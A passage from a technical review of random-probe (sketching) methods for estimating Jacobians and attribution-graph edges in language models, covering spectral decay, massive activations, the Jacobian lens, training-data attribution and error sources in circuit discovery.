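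Depth explains part of the concentration. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, develop a theory in which the gaps between singular values grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if each layer stretches one direction 10% more than another, and nothing mixes them, then after 32 layers the first has been stretched 1.1³², or about 21, times as much as the second. Layers in real models do mix directions. Fernando and Guitchounts found that a layer's strongest output directions barely overlap with the next layer's strongest input directions.

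They traced the low rank mainly to non-normality, a property of matrices whose eigenvectors aren't at right angles. Such a matrix can greatly amplify some inputs even if all its eigenvalues are small. When they removed the non-normal part of each layer but kept the eigenvalues, the rank of Llama's full product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they doubled that part, the rank fell to 2.5.

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, found even lower ranks for single inputs. Golden froze the attention patterns, normalization denominators and activation gates at their values on the prompt. This reduces the model to one matrix per input token, and together these matrices reproduce the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden measured each matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Over 100 short phrases,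 the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The effective rank always lies between the stable rank and its square, so a matrix with a stable rank of 1.06 has an effective rank of at most 1.12 and acts almost entirely along one direction.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the widest range of text in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The 96 prompts included six languages, code, poems, contracts and recipes. Each Jacobian links the residual stream in the middle of the model to the last block, one token later. They fitted the singular values with power laws, which suit a spectrum with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

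### Why an average over prompts can look different

One measurement appears to contradict this. In GPT-2-medium, an older model with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, the Jacobian averaged over many prompts needs 562 to 858 directions, depending on the layer, to cover 90% of its squared size, so its spectrum looks nearly flat.

Averaging Jacobians across prompts can flatten their spectrum. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a constructed example in which every Jacobian has the same steeply decaying singular values, randomly reassigned to directions for each prompt. Every direction is strong on some prompts and weak on others, so all directions are equally strong in the average. With two directions, suppose the singular values are 1 and 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.1 and 1 on the other half. Each Jacobian has an effective rank of about 1.02, but the average has two singular values of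 0.55 and an effective rank of 2.

Averaging can also make the spectrum steeper. In another example from the same paper, each Jacobian has two equally strong directions, but the effect of one changes sign from prompt to prompt and cancels in the average, leaving only the other direction. The average therefore keeps the directions that act consistently across prompts, and its spectrum can be flatter or steeper than those of the individual Jacobians.

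The measure of dimension matters too. A matrix with five singular values of 10 and 1,019 singular values of 1 needs about 870 directions to cover 90% of its squared size, because the many weak directions add up. Yet its effective rank is only 45, since the five strong directions dominate the fourth powers used to compute it. The figures for GPT-2-medium are therefore compatible with a few strong directions even in the averaged Jacobian.

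An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so averaged spectra are a poor guide to its probe noise.

### The Jacobian inside an attribution graph

None of these spectra comes from the exact Jacobian that an attribution graph uses. In the frozen model, an edge includes only paths through the residual stream and the attention heads. Golden also freezes attention and normalization but keeps the paths through the MLPs. Fernando and Guitchounts also keep the MLP paths, and they ran each layer on one token at a time, so no token could attend to another.

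For an edge between two features at the same token position, the residual stream carries every direction forward unchanged, and the attention heads add to it. The resulting Jacobian probably has many singular values near 1 and perhaps a few much larger ones, like the matrix with an effective rank of 45.

There is no such direct path between different positions, because information can move between them only through attention heads. A head can't pass on more directions than its width, which is 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. If one head carries most of the effect, the Jacobian has at most about 128 strong directions, and the effective rank may be far lower. The measurements by Ostrow and colleagues are the closest to this case because they also link different positions, but they include the MLPs.

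### Block sizes: the noise has a ceiling

For the squared size of a block, the effective rank r gives a simple limit on the noise. The variance of one sign probe is at most twice the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Dividing by the square of the block's squared size gives a relative variance of at most 2/r, so with p probes the relative standard deviation is at most

√(2/(p·r))

The table below applies this to a 2,304 × 2,304 block with singular values 1, 2^−α, 3^−α and so on. The block's width matches that of Gemma-2 (2B), but the exponents are illustrative and not fitted to a real model.

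| Exponent α | Share of squared size in the strongest direction | Entropy-based rank | Effective rank | Highest standard deviation with 8 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.04% | 2,304 | 2,304 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 12% | about 300 | 42 | 8% |
| 1 | 61% | 5.1 | 2.5 | 32% |

Even in the worst case, where one direction accounts for the whole block, 8 probes give a standard deviation of at most 50%, and 200 probes reduce it to 10%. Reaching 10% takes 80 probes when α = 1 and only 5 when α = 1/2.

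Guaranteeing a relative error of at most 10% with 95% probability takes many more probes. The formula by Cortinovis and Kressner gives 2 probes for the flat spectrum, about 390 for α = 1/2 and about 2,000 for α = 1. For matrices like Golden's, with a stable rank close to 1, it gives more than the 2,200 probes of the general bound, so knowing the spectrum doesn't reduce the number needed.

Using 8 probes for each node's Jacobian, the upper end of Krasnovsky's suggestion, is therefore reasonable for telling apart blocks whose squared sizes differ by a factor of ten. If the spectrum is steep, 8 probes won't reliably separate blocks that differ by 20%.

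### Signed edges: no ceiling

A steep spectrum can add far more error to the estimate of a single edge. With a probe in the residual stream, the noise is proportional to the full length of the source's contribution when it reaches the target, and most of that length may lie in a direction the target doesn't read.

Suppose the Jacobian has one singular value of 20 and 2,303 singular values of 1. A source writes a vector of length 1 into the stream, with a component of 0.3 along the stretched direction. The Jacobian stretches that component to 6 and leaves the rest with a length of about 0.95. The target's encoder vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the stretched component, so only the rest contributes to the edge, which is 0.3.

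The contribution has a length of about 6.1, so the cosine between it and the encoder vector is 0.3/6.1, or about 0.05. The estimate from one probe has a standard deviation of about 20 times the edge, so reducing that to 20% of the edge requires averaging about 10,000 probes.

If the large singular value were 1 like the others, the edge would still be 0.3, but 280 probes would be enough. If it were 100, 250,000 probes would be needed. The number of probes grows without limit, with the square of the largest singular value, even though the edge stays the same.

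The block estimate needs few probes for the same Jacobian. The Jacobian's effective rank is about 45, so 8 probes estimate its squared size with a standard deviation of at most about 7.5%. A researcher who sees stable block sizes across probes could easily conclude that the edges are stable too, but some edges need a thousand times as many probes.

Placing the random signs on the targets helps, because a stretched direction then adds noise only if some target's encoder vector has a component along it. But suppose the same contribution reaches 7,500 targets whose encoder vectors point in random directions. Each vector has a small component along the stretched direction, and together these raise the source's outgoing norm from 1.8 to about 11. Estimating the edge of 0.3 to within 20% then takes about 33,000 probes, compared with about 900 without the stretched direction. The exact method needs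 7,500 passes in either case.

A stretched direction also makes unrelated sources look alike. If two sources each have a component of 0.3 along it but nothing else in common, the cosine between their lists of outgoing edges is about 0.98 in the example, because the stretched component dominates both lists. Their errors are therefore almost perfectly correlated, and one unlucky set of signs could make dozens of unrelated features appear to promote the same target in a sketch.

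These figures assume an unfavorable case, in which the edge lies entirely outside the stretched direction. If the target depends mainly on that direction, the cosine is high and a few dozen probes may be enough. This is likely to be true of the strongest edges, since the model amplifies what they carry. But an explanation that depends on a weaker, more specific edge could easily need more probes.

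### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values far above all the others at certain tokens, usually including the first. Researchers call these massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that they sit in very few fixed coordinates, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and act like bias terms, which are fixed amounts the model adds regardless of the input. After they appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that hold them.

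Most of the outliers originate at a single early point in the model. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they first appear in an MLP and that the residual stream then carries most of them forward. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, in Qwen3-4B, the vector at the affected token has almost the same direction across different inputs and tasks.

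With a sign probe in the stream, a massive coordinate can lower or raise the noise. Suppose a source's contribution is (10, 1, 1):

| Target's encoder vector | Edge | Standard deviation, sign probe | Standard deviation, Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The first target depends on the massive coordinate, and the random sign on that coordinate cancels, so the main part of the estimate is exact. The second target does not depend on the massive coordinate, but the probe still multiplies that coordinate by a random sign and adds it to the estimate, so the noise is ten times the size of the edge. Random-sign probes have almost no advantage over Gaussian probes for the second target.

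A massive activation also affects the other features at its token, because it raises the normalization denominator. If one of 2,304 coordinates is 1,000 and the rest are about 1, the denominator is about 21 instead of 1. Edges from ordinary features at that token then shrink by a factor of about 21, unless they depend on the massive coordinate. This shrinkage is present in the exact graph, and it makes those edges easy to lose in noise.

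In an attribution graph, the source of the massive activation is a feature or error node at the affected token. Since later tokens attend to that token, the source may have edges to very many targets. If the random signs are on the targets, the source's large edges add error only to the estimates of its own edges, but if the signs are on the sources, they add error to the estimates for every target the source reaches. In the second case, if a target has an edge of 20 from the massive source, estimating another incoming edge of size 1 to within 20% takes about 10,000 probes.

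This is a strong reason to put the signs on the targets, or at least to compute the edges of such sources exactly. Some researchers leave the affected tokens out instead. Ostrow and colleagues skipped the first 16 tokens of each text because of these activations when they fitted their averaged Jacobians. That works for an average over long documents, but it would remove every token from the graph of a 12-token prompt.

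Changing the architecture may not remove the problem either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves too many functions, by giving models a separate, protected channel for the answer. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, the same kind of outlier formed inside the new channel, at the first token and in a fixed coordinate. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger. These models are very small, but massive activations look similar in much larger ones.

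### How unequal are the edges?

Very unequal edges are good for probes, unlike a steep spectrum. The best measurements of this inequality come from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which trained a one-layer transformer and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights. A virtual weight is the strength of the connection between two units, such as a token and a feature, and it doesn't depend on the prompt.

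For the token "IN", the virtual weights to the 4,096 possible next tokens are roughly normally distributed, and their median size is about a third of the largest. This is close to the worst case for probes, because when half of the weights are at least a third of the largest, the outgoing norm is at least 15 times the largest weight. Estimating even that weight to within 20% would take at least 5,600 probes, while the exact method needs 4,096 passes.

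Turner and colleagues also measured each weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's output probabilities on real text), which is far more unequal. For "IN", effectiveness is roughly lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed) and spans 10 orders of magnitude, and the maximum is 10,000 times the median. Effectiveness grows with the square of a weight's effect on the logits, so the largest effect is closer to 100 times the median effect. If 4,096 edges were lognormally distributed with that ratio of maximum to median, the outgoing norm would be only about three times the largest edge, and about 200 probes would estimate that edge to within 20%.

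The noise in a sketch depends on the edges' raw sizes, not their effectiveness, so a large edge adds noise to the source's other edges even if it never matters to the output. For example, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They are useless or harmful, and they exist because the model has to fit many features into a narrow stream. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, while removing the same share by raw size raised it much more.

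Attribution graphs avoid many of these interference weights because a graph includes only the features active on its prompt, and many of the pairs the weights join are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. Edges also scale with activations, which makes their sizes even more unequal.

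Some evidence suggests that edge weights in real graphs are quite unequal. In Parekh's graphs of two small models, a core of at most 265 edges held more than 70% of the total absolute edge weight. If weight is also concentrated within individual sources, probes should find the main edges of many sources quickly. But most of the total could instead come from a few very strong sources, while most of the others have only weak edges of similar weight, which probes estimate badly.

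In a sketch, random signs should therefore go only on targets that are active on the prompt. Including every feature in the transcoder, or every word in the vocabulary, would still take only one backward pass, but each extra target would add its squared edge to the source's noise, and many of those edges would be interference that the exact graph leaves out.

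## What have random probes achieved on real networks?

Researchers have used random probes on networks with up to 8 billion parameters, and the results they checked were mostly good. But these problems were easier than estimating an attribution graph. Some researchers averaged the estimates over many inputs or combined millions of matrix entries into one number. Others used random projections only to compress gradients they had already computed exactly, so extra projections needed no extra backward passes.

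### A score for whole circuits

Krasnovsky proposed the score for a circuit's coherence in September 2025, hoping it would be lower when a model makes up an answer. The score combines two quantities, only one of which needs random probes.

Inconsistency measures how far each target's activation is from what the source's activation and the Jacobian predict. Computing it takes one exact forward-mode pass per source node, or 10 to 20 passes for a medium-sized circuit.

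Emergence is the amount of information the whole circuit transmits, minus the total for its parts. For a Jacobian J, Krasnovsky measures this information as

½ log det(I + αJ′J)

where α is the assumed strength of the signal relative to the noise. If α is small, the result is close to α/2 times the squared size of J, which random probes can estimate. The recommended 4 to 12 probes per Jacobian are for this estimate. The full score takes about 50 to 200 Jacobian products, which Krasnovsky equates to 2 to 6 forward passes through the model.

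In the six-node simulation, which used no probes, the average score over 100 random versions fell as noise increased, as intended. The approximation for small α would have been poor here, because the simulation sets α to 1 and the largest singular value of each branch should be about 2. The direction with that singular value adds 0.8 to the exact measure but 2 to the approximation.

Emergence is also risky to estimate from so few probes because it is the difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the whole circuit scores 10 and its parts add up to 9. With 10 probes and an effective rank of 2.5, the standard deviation of the whole circuit's score can be as high as 2.8, nearly three times the difference. Krasnovsky also sets negative differences to zero, so noise around zero raises the average score, much as it creates false weight in pruning.

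### A graph built from random signs

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) came closer to sketching a graph. They divided each layer's activity into a new set of directions, treated these directions as features, and drew edges between features in neighboring layers. They applied the method to two small language models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, and to a transformer trained on modular addition.

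Each edge measures how strongly a source feature affects a target feature, as the root mean square of that effect over every text and token position in the dataset. Computing this exactly requires a separate gradient for each target feature at each position. The edges were instead estimated by giving the positions random signs and computing one gradient per target feature for all positions together.

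Suppose a source changes its target by 3 at one position and by 1 at another, so the sum of squares is 10. With random signs, the combined effect is equally likely to have size 4 or 2. The squares of these, 16 and 4, average to 10.

Bushnaq and colleagues used one random sign vector per text in all their experiments. One vector gives an exact result for layers without attention, because these layers pass no information between positions. For attention layers, they found the error from using one vector was typically small compared with the error from using a limited number of texts, although they give no figures.

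They also tried putting random signs on the target features while computing the new directions. The error was large even with as many probes as features, so they went back to computing one exact gradient per feature. This is the closest published test of the step that a sketched attribution graph depends on.

The failure may be partly because finding the directions required the eigenvectors of a matrix, including weak ones, and random probes distort these badly. If all the true eigenvalues for one text were 1, a calculation with as many probes as features would give estimates ranging from nearly 0 to about 4. Averaging over many texts, with new random signs for each, would narrow that range. An attribution graph needs only its strongest edges, so it could tolerate more error. But its estimates can't be averaged over texts, and its edges have signs, which squaring removes.

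### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read which words a model's internal state would tend to make it say. For each layer, they compute Jacobians, which describe how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average these over positions and 1,000 prompts. To score every token in the vocabulary, they multiply an activation by the average Jacobian and then apply the model's usual output step.

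The exact method takes one backward pass per residual dimension per prompt. Each pass starts from one coordinate of the final residual stream, at all target positions at once, and gives one row of each earlier layer's Jacobian. GPT-2-medium needs 1,024 passes per prompt, which take about 22 seconds on one L4 graphics card, or between six and seven hours for 1,000 prompts.

In measurements on GPT-2-medium, the error in the average falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so 400 prompts give half the error of 100. By 100 prompts, the error is already smaller than the difference between two lenses fitted to separate halves of the text. Early layers converge more slowly than late ones. The error at layer 4 is about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 needs about 16 times as many prompts for the same accuracy. Early layers also need more prompts before their top five tokens agree with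 those of a reference lens.

Each Jacobian in these measurements was exact, so the error comes from differences between prompts. Random probes would add their own noise to it.

### Fitting the lens with 32 probes per prompt

An open replication, *jspace-lenses*, includes a lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fitted with 32 random projections on each of 1,000 prompts. The model has 4,096 residual dimensions, so this takes 128 times fewer passes than the exact recipe. The replication also includes a lens fitted with the same number of projections for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 3,584 dimensions. Neither lens comes with a comparison against an exact one, so the probe noise below is calculated rather than measured.

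The calculation assumes random signs at the output, new signs for every prompt, and the same Jacobian on every prompt. A token's score depends on the cosine between its output vector and the vector the lens produces. One probe estimates that cosine with a standard deviation of about 1, and averaging reduces the noise as usual:

| | One prompt | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes with 32 probes per prompt | 32 | 32,000 |
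| Backward passes for an exact result | 4,096 | 4.1 million |
| Total error in the matrix, relative to its size | 11.3 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation of one token's cosine | 0.18 | 0.0056 |
| Likely highest cosine from noise alone, among 128,000 tokens | 0.8 | 0.025 |

A token whose true cosine is 0.2 would be lost among thousands of false ones with one prompt but would stand out easily with 1,000, even though the matrix as a whole still has an error of 36%. The lens can work well with 32 probes per prompt because it uses 32,000 probes in total to estimate one matrix. Using 32,000 probes on a single prompt would take nearly eight times as many passes as computing that prompt's Jacobian exactly.

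Real Jacobians differ between prompts. These differences partly cancel in the average, but each still adds probe noise, so the noise is larger relative to the average. The program also draws new sign vectors for each prompt. If it reused the same 32, the errors would stay as large as with one prompt, no matter how many prompts it averaged.

### Why more inputs are better than more probes

Suppose the goal is the average squared size of a Jacobian block over many prompts. Let v be the standard deviation of the true sizes between prompts, as a fraction of their average. One probe has a relative variance of at most 2. With N prompts and R probes on each, the relative variance of the overall average is then at most

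(v² + 2(1 + v²)/R)/N

For a fixed total of B = N × R backward passes, this equals (R·v² + 2(1 + v²))/B, which is smallest when R is 1. If v is 1 and we can afford 1,000 passes, the highest standard deviation is:

| Probes per prompt | Prompts | Highest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 100 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 32% |

A new prompt reduces both the probe noise and the error from having too few prompts, while another probe on the same prompt reduces only the probe noise. Bushnaq and colleagues also advise using more data points before more probes. The formula leaves out the forward pass that each new prompt requires, so in practice a few probes per prompt can be the better choice.

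Akbari and colleagues applied this reasoning to their robot-control models. They used 12 probes per input, which added up to about 131,000 backward passes, compared with about 4.9 million for exact Jacobians. Their matrices are typically about 1,000 wide, so the total number of probes is more than 100 times the width. They also used the resulting sensitivities to predict how much rounding one layer's numbers to four bits would change the robot's actions. Across 300 layers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured changes.

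They used Gaussian probes because they wanted the strongest directions of each matrix, and Gaussian noise doesn't favor any coordinate axis. *JLD* (2026) uses Gaussian probes in a similar way to find the directions in image features that most affect the output of DINOv2-S, a small image model. Each backward pass gives a gradient for every patch of an image. The program adds these into a 384 × 384 matrix and keeps its 64 strongest directions. The fit takes about 35 seconds on one A100 graphics card.

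An attribution graph can't use probes from other prompts, because those prompts' graphs have different features and edges. Averaging over prompts would also remove much of the dependence on context that researchers want the graph to show. Gurnee and colleagues average because a single-prompt Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with its use of that concept in the current context. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested exact Jacobians at individual activations in Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models, and suggests that their dependence on context adds noise and probably makes them worse as lenses.

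### When exact passes are enough

If only a few tokens matter, one backward pass from each token's output vector gives the exact lens direction for that token, without fitting the whole lens. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* uses this shortcut, with 25 documents per lens. Its results match a brute-force Jacobian to within about 5 parts in 10 million. The same code reproduced a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B on 12 concept tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

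For 12 tokens, the shortcut takes 12 exact passes per prompt, fewer than the 32 random passes in *jspace-lenses*. Exact passes are also the better choice for finding what drives a dozen chosen features in an attribution graph, since a dozen passes are enough. Random probes become useful when there are thousands of targets and nobody knows yet which ones matter.

### Training-data attribution

Researchers have tested random projection most thoroughly in training-data attribution, which tries to find the training examples that influenced a model's output. The inner product of two examples' gradients is a simple measure of how much one influences the other. If it is large and positive, a training step on one example also reduces the model's loss on the other. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every training example takes too much memory. Random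 projection compresses each gradient to D numbers while approximately preserving the inner products.

A sketch of an attribution graph compresses each source's outgoing edges in the same way.

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, compared projected and exact scores for 4,096 pairs of examples, using GPT-2 and text from Wikipedia. The number of dimensions needed depended strongly on how the program generated the random projection:

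| Projection method | Dimensions for a correlation of 0.95 | Dimensions for a correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| FJL, FFD and AFFD | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| AFJL | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| QK | 16,384 | 131,072 |

All five methods use structured random matrices, which are faster to apply than matrices with fully independent entries. QK was the fastest on both kinds of hardware Schioppa tested, but it needed 16 times as many dimensions as the best three. A probe count measured for one kind of random vector may therefore be far too low for another.

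Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 took eight times as many dimensions. This is about what one would expect from the usual rule that variance is inversely proportional to the number of probes, which predicts a factor of 5.3. Schioppa's dimensions are all powers of two, so the next available factor is 8.

A correlation of 0.95 still allows many mistakes in a ranking. If the true scores and the noise are normally distributed, about 10% of all pairs of scores would be in the wrong order. At 0.99, about 4.5% would be. Most of these mistakes involve scores that are close together. The correlation also doesn't show whether the top ten examples are right, and people usually read the top of the list.

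Schioppa also tested the common alternative of using the exact gradient for only one layer. The best layer reached a correlation of 0.90, the first layer 0.75, and the token embeddings only 0.16, so a noisy projection of the whole gradient was better than an exact calculation on part of it. This doesn't mean that random probes would beat a partial attribution graph. Each gradient inner product is a sum over all layers, so leaving out a layer changes it, but leaving some targets out of a graph doesn't change the edges into the remaining ones.

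Training-data attribution differs from attribution graphs mainly in how much compute each probe takes. In training-data attribution, one backward pass computes the whole gradient, which the program can then project onto thousands of random directions without another pass. In an attribution graph, every new probe needs its own backward pass. A thousand dimensions is a modest size for a gradient sketch, but running a thousand probes on an attribution graph would take more than an eighth of the 7,500 passes needed for an exact graph at the default cap.

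In *FLASHSKETCH*, Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci (2026) rearranged a sparse random projection to suit the memory of graphics cards. Their version ran about 1.7 times as fast as the best earlier methods, averaged over several tasks that included training-data attribution. A faster projection would save little time on an attribution graph, because applying the random signs already takes almost no time compared with the backward passes.

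### When the calculation includes an inverse

More advanced methods of training-data attribution use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for more. With g and h as the gradients of a training example and a test example, the score is

g′(F + λI)⁻¹h

where F is a curvature matrix that describes how sensitive the model is in each direction. The number λ, called the ridge, keeps the inverse from growing too large in directions where F is close to zero.

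Researchers often justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that it approximately preserves distances between vectors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that preserving distances isn't enough for influence functions, which depend on the inverse of F. The projection also changes F, and a small change in a matrix can greatly change its inverse.

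Without a ridge, the projection provably needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of F. With fewer, no guarantee on the relative error can hold for every gradient. For a large model, the rank is often close to the number of training examples, so projection could save very little.

With a ridge, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to

(d_λ + log(1/δ))/ε²

where ε is the allowed error, δ is the chance of failure, and d_λ is the effective dimension. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of F, the effective dimension is the sum of μ_i/(μ_i + λ). Eigenvalues far above λ count as about 1, and those far below it count as almost nothing. For example, suppose F has rank 5,000 and eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is only about 15.

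Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples, and found that a projection dimension 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. In the example above, that would be 150 to 1,500 dimensions instead of at least 5,000. A larger ridge makes the projection more accurate, but it can make the exact score less useful by discarding information about the curvature. The best ridge for finding influential examples was usually an intermediate one.

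Random projection adds a further error when part of a test gradient lies outside the directions F covers. The exact score ignores that part, but random projection mixes it with the rest, so some of it leaks into the result, much like a phantom edge in a sketched graph. Hu and colleagues prove that the leakage shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of dimensions.

The edges of an attribution graph are plain inner products, so estimating them doesn't require an inverse, and the earlier bounds on edge errors apply. But pruning uses the inverse of I − W, where W is the table of edge shares. The theorems by Hu and colleagues don't cover this inverse, because W isn't a symmetric curvature matrix.

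### Neural tangent kernels

Random probes have produced some of their most impressive savings on neural tangent kernels. When a training step changes a network's weights to adjust one output, other outputs change too. The kernel is a table of how strongly each pair of outputs is linked in this way. It equals JJ′, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

*Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation* (Hazelden, 2025) compared random estimates with exact values on small networks. One network, with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons, recognized handwritten digits. With 512 images and 10 outputs per image, its kernel had 5,120 rows. Sixty random samples were enough to estimate, to within 1%, the kernel's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), its effective rank, and its alignment with the kernel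 from before training. This took about 1% as long as the exact calculation.

Greater accuracy took longer, especially for the effective rank. Reaching an error of 0.01% took 7.5% of the exact computation's running time for the norm and alignment, but about 25% for the effective rank.

Random probes saved even more time on a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step. Computing the exact trace of its 48,000-row kernel took 26 minutes. Random probes estimated it to within 1% in less than a tenth of a second.

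Most of these results use Hutch++, which uses some of its passes to find the strongest directions and random probes only for what remains. Hazelden also tested a simpler trace estimator that needs only backward passes, which attribution libraries already have. On a 15-layer network with a kernel of 3,200 rows, the simpler estimator was the fastest way to get a rough estimate with fewer than 100 samples. Hutch++ was better for high accuracy, reaching an error below one part in a million with about 600 samples.

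In all of these successes, the probes estimated numbers that summarize a whole matrix. If we used 60 plain sign probes to estimate each of the digit kernel's roughly 26 million entries, the total error would be about nine times the kernel's norm.

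## How large is probe noise beside the other errors in circuit discovery?

The number of probes worth running depends on the errors that would remain without any probe noise. If an exact attribution graph is only a rough guide to what the model does, running thousands of extra probes to match its edges to within 1% is a waste.

When two errors are independent, their variances add. If the existing error has a standard deviation of 1 and the probe noise has a standard deviation of r, the total is √(1 + r²):

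| Probe noise, relative to the existing error | Total error | Probes, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1.05 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 1.005 | 100 |

Probe noise a third as large as the existing error raises the total error by about 5%. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the existing error takes 11 times as many probes and lowers the total by less than 5%, so a third is a sensible place to stop, as long as the errors are independent.

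### First-order estimates

The best measurements of the other errors come from coarser graphs, whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. The standard test for an edge in these graphs is activation patching, which takes a separate forward pass for each edge. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, replaces the value the edge carries on the first prompt with its value on the second, and records how much an output score changes.

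*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in each edge's value by the gradient of the output score. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the score as a straight-line function of each edge's value. Suppose the score is 2z − z², where z is an edge's value, and the replacement moves z from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 2, so EAP predicts a change of 2, but the real change is 1.

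*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version called EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over several points between the two values. In the example, the gradients at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 2, 1 and 0, and their average, 1, gives the right answer.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. Together, these figures imply that both sets of scores have nearly the same spread, so most of the low slope comes from the weak correlation. Syed and colleagues instead take the slope to mean that EAP overestimates effects about twofold.

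On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered known circuits better than a slower method based on exact patching. On one of these tasks, the scores of edges in the known circuit had 17 times the standard deviation of the other scores. With a difference that large, EAP can recover most of the circuit even when individual scores have large errors.

### How much circuits vary with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first posted in October 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the stability of these circuits in gpt2-small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to name Mary. In Greater-Than, it has to complete a sentence about a war with an end year later than the start year. The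 third task is making a verb agree with its subject.

Exact patching effects were computed for every edge in gpt2-small on individual prompts. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then extracted circuits with EAP-IG from changed data and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits (shared edges divided by edges in either). A bootstrap resample draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and they drew 100 of these. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which gpt2-small gave the same circuit every time, so the last column covers only the five combinations of model and task that went through all three tests:

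| Change to the data | Average overlap, as reported | Average over the same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Bootstrapping changes circuits much more than new data does, which is odd because a resample and a fresh dataset of the same size should shift an average by similar amounts. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrapped circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in the number of prompts.

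Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, one circuit had an overlap of 0.07 with the median circuit. One of the two had nine edges and the other six, which implies that they shared a single edge. But every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so these are mostly differences between circuits that don't work.

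The results for gpt2-small on Greater-Than are more encouraging. Across 330 circuits extracted with many settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that, for one model and one task, circuits vary with reasonable analytic choices, but less than random circuits of the same size do (0.27 against 0.42 on its instability measure).

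Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average bootstrap overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 89% of their edges.

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so this variation between prompts is not an error in it. A low bootstrap overlap therefore doesn't justify a noisy sketch of a single graph. The variation matters when a researcher wants to describe a whole task. Suppose the weight of the edge between two features has a standard deviation across prompts of half its mean. Probe noise with a standard deviation of a sixth of the mean on each prompt then raises the total standard deviation by only 5%. If the probes use new random signs for each prompt, averaging over prompts reduces both the variation and the probe noise.

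### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

First-order estimates also have a systematic error, which has the same value however often one repeats the calculation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace it to the curvature of the output score. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the main part of the error is

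½ δ′Hδ

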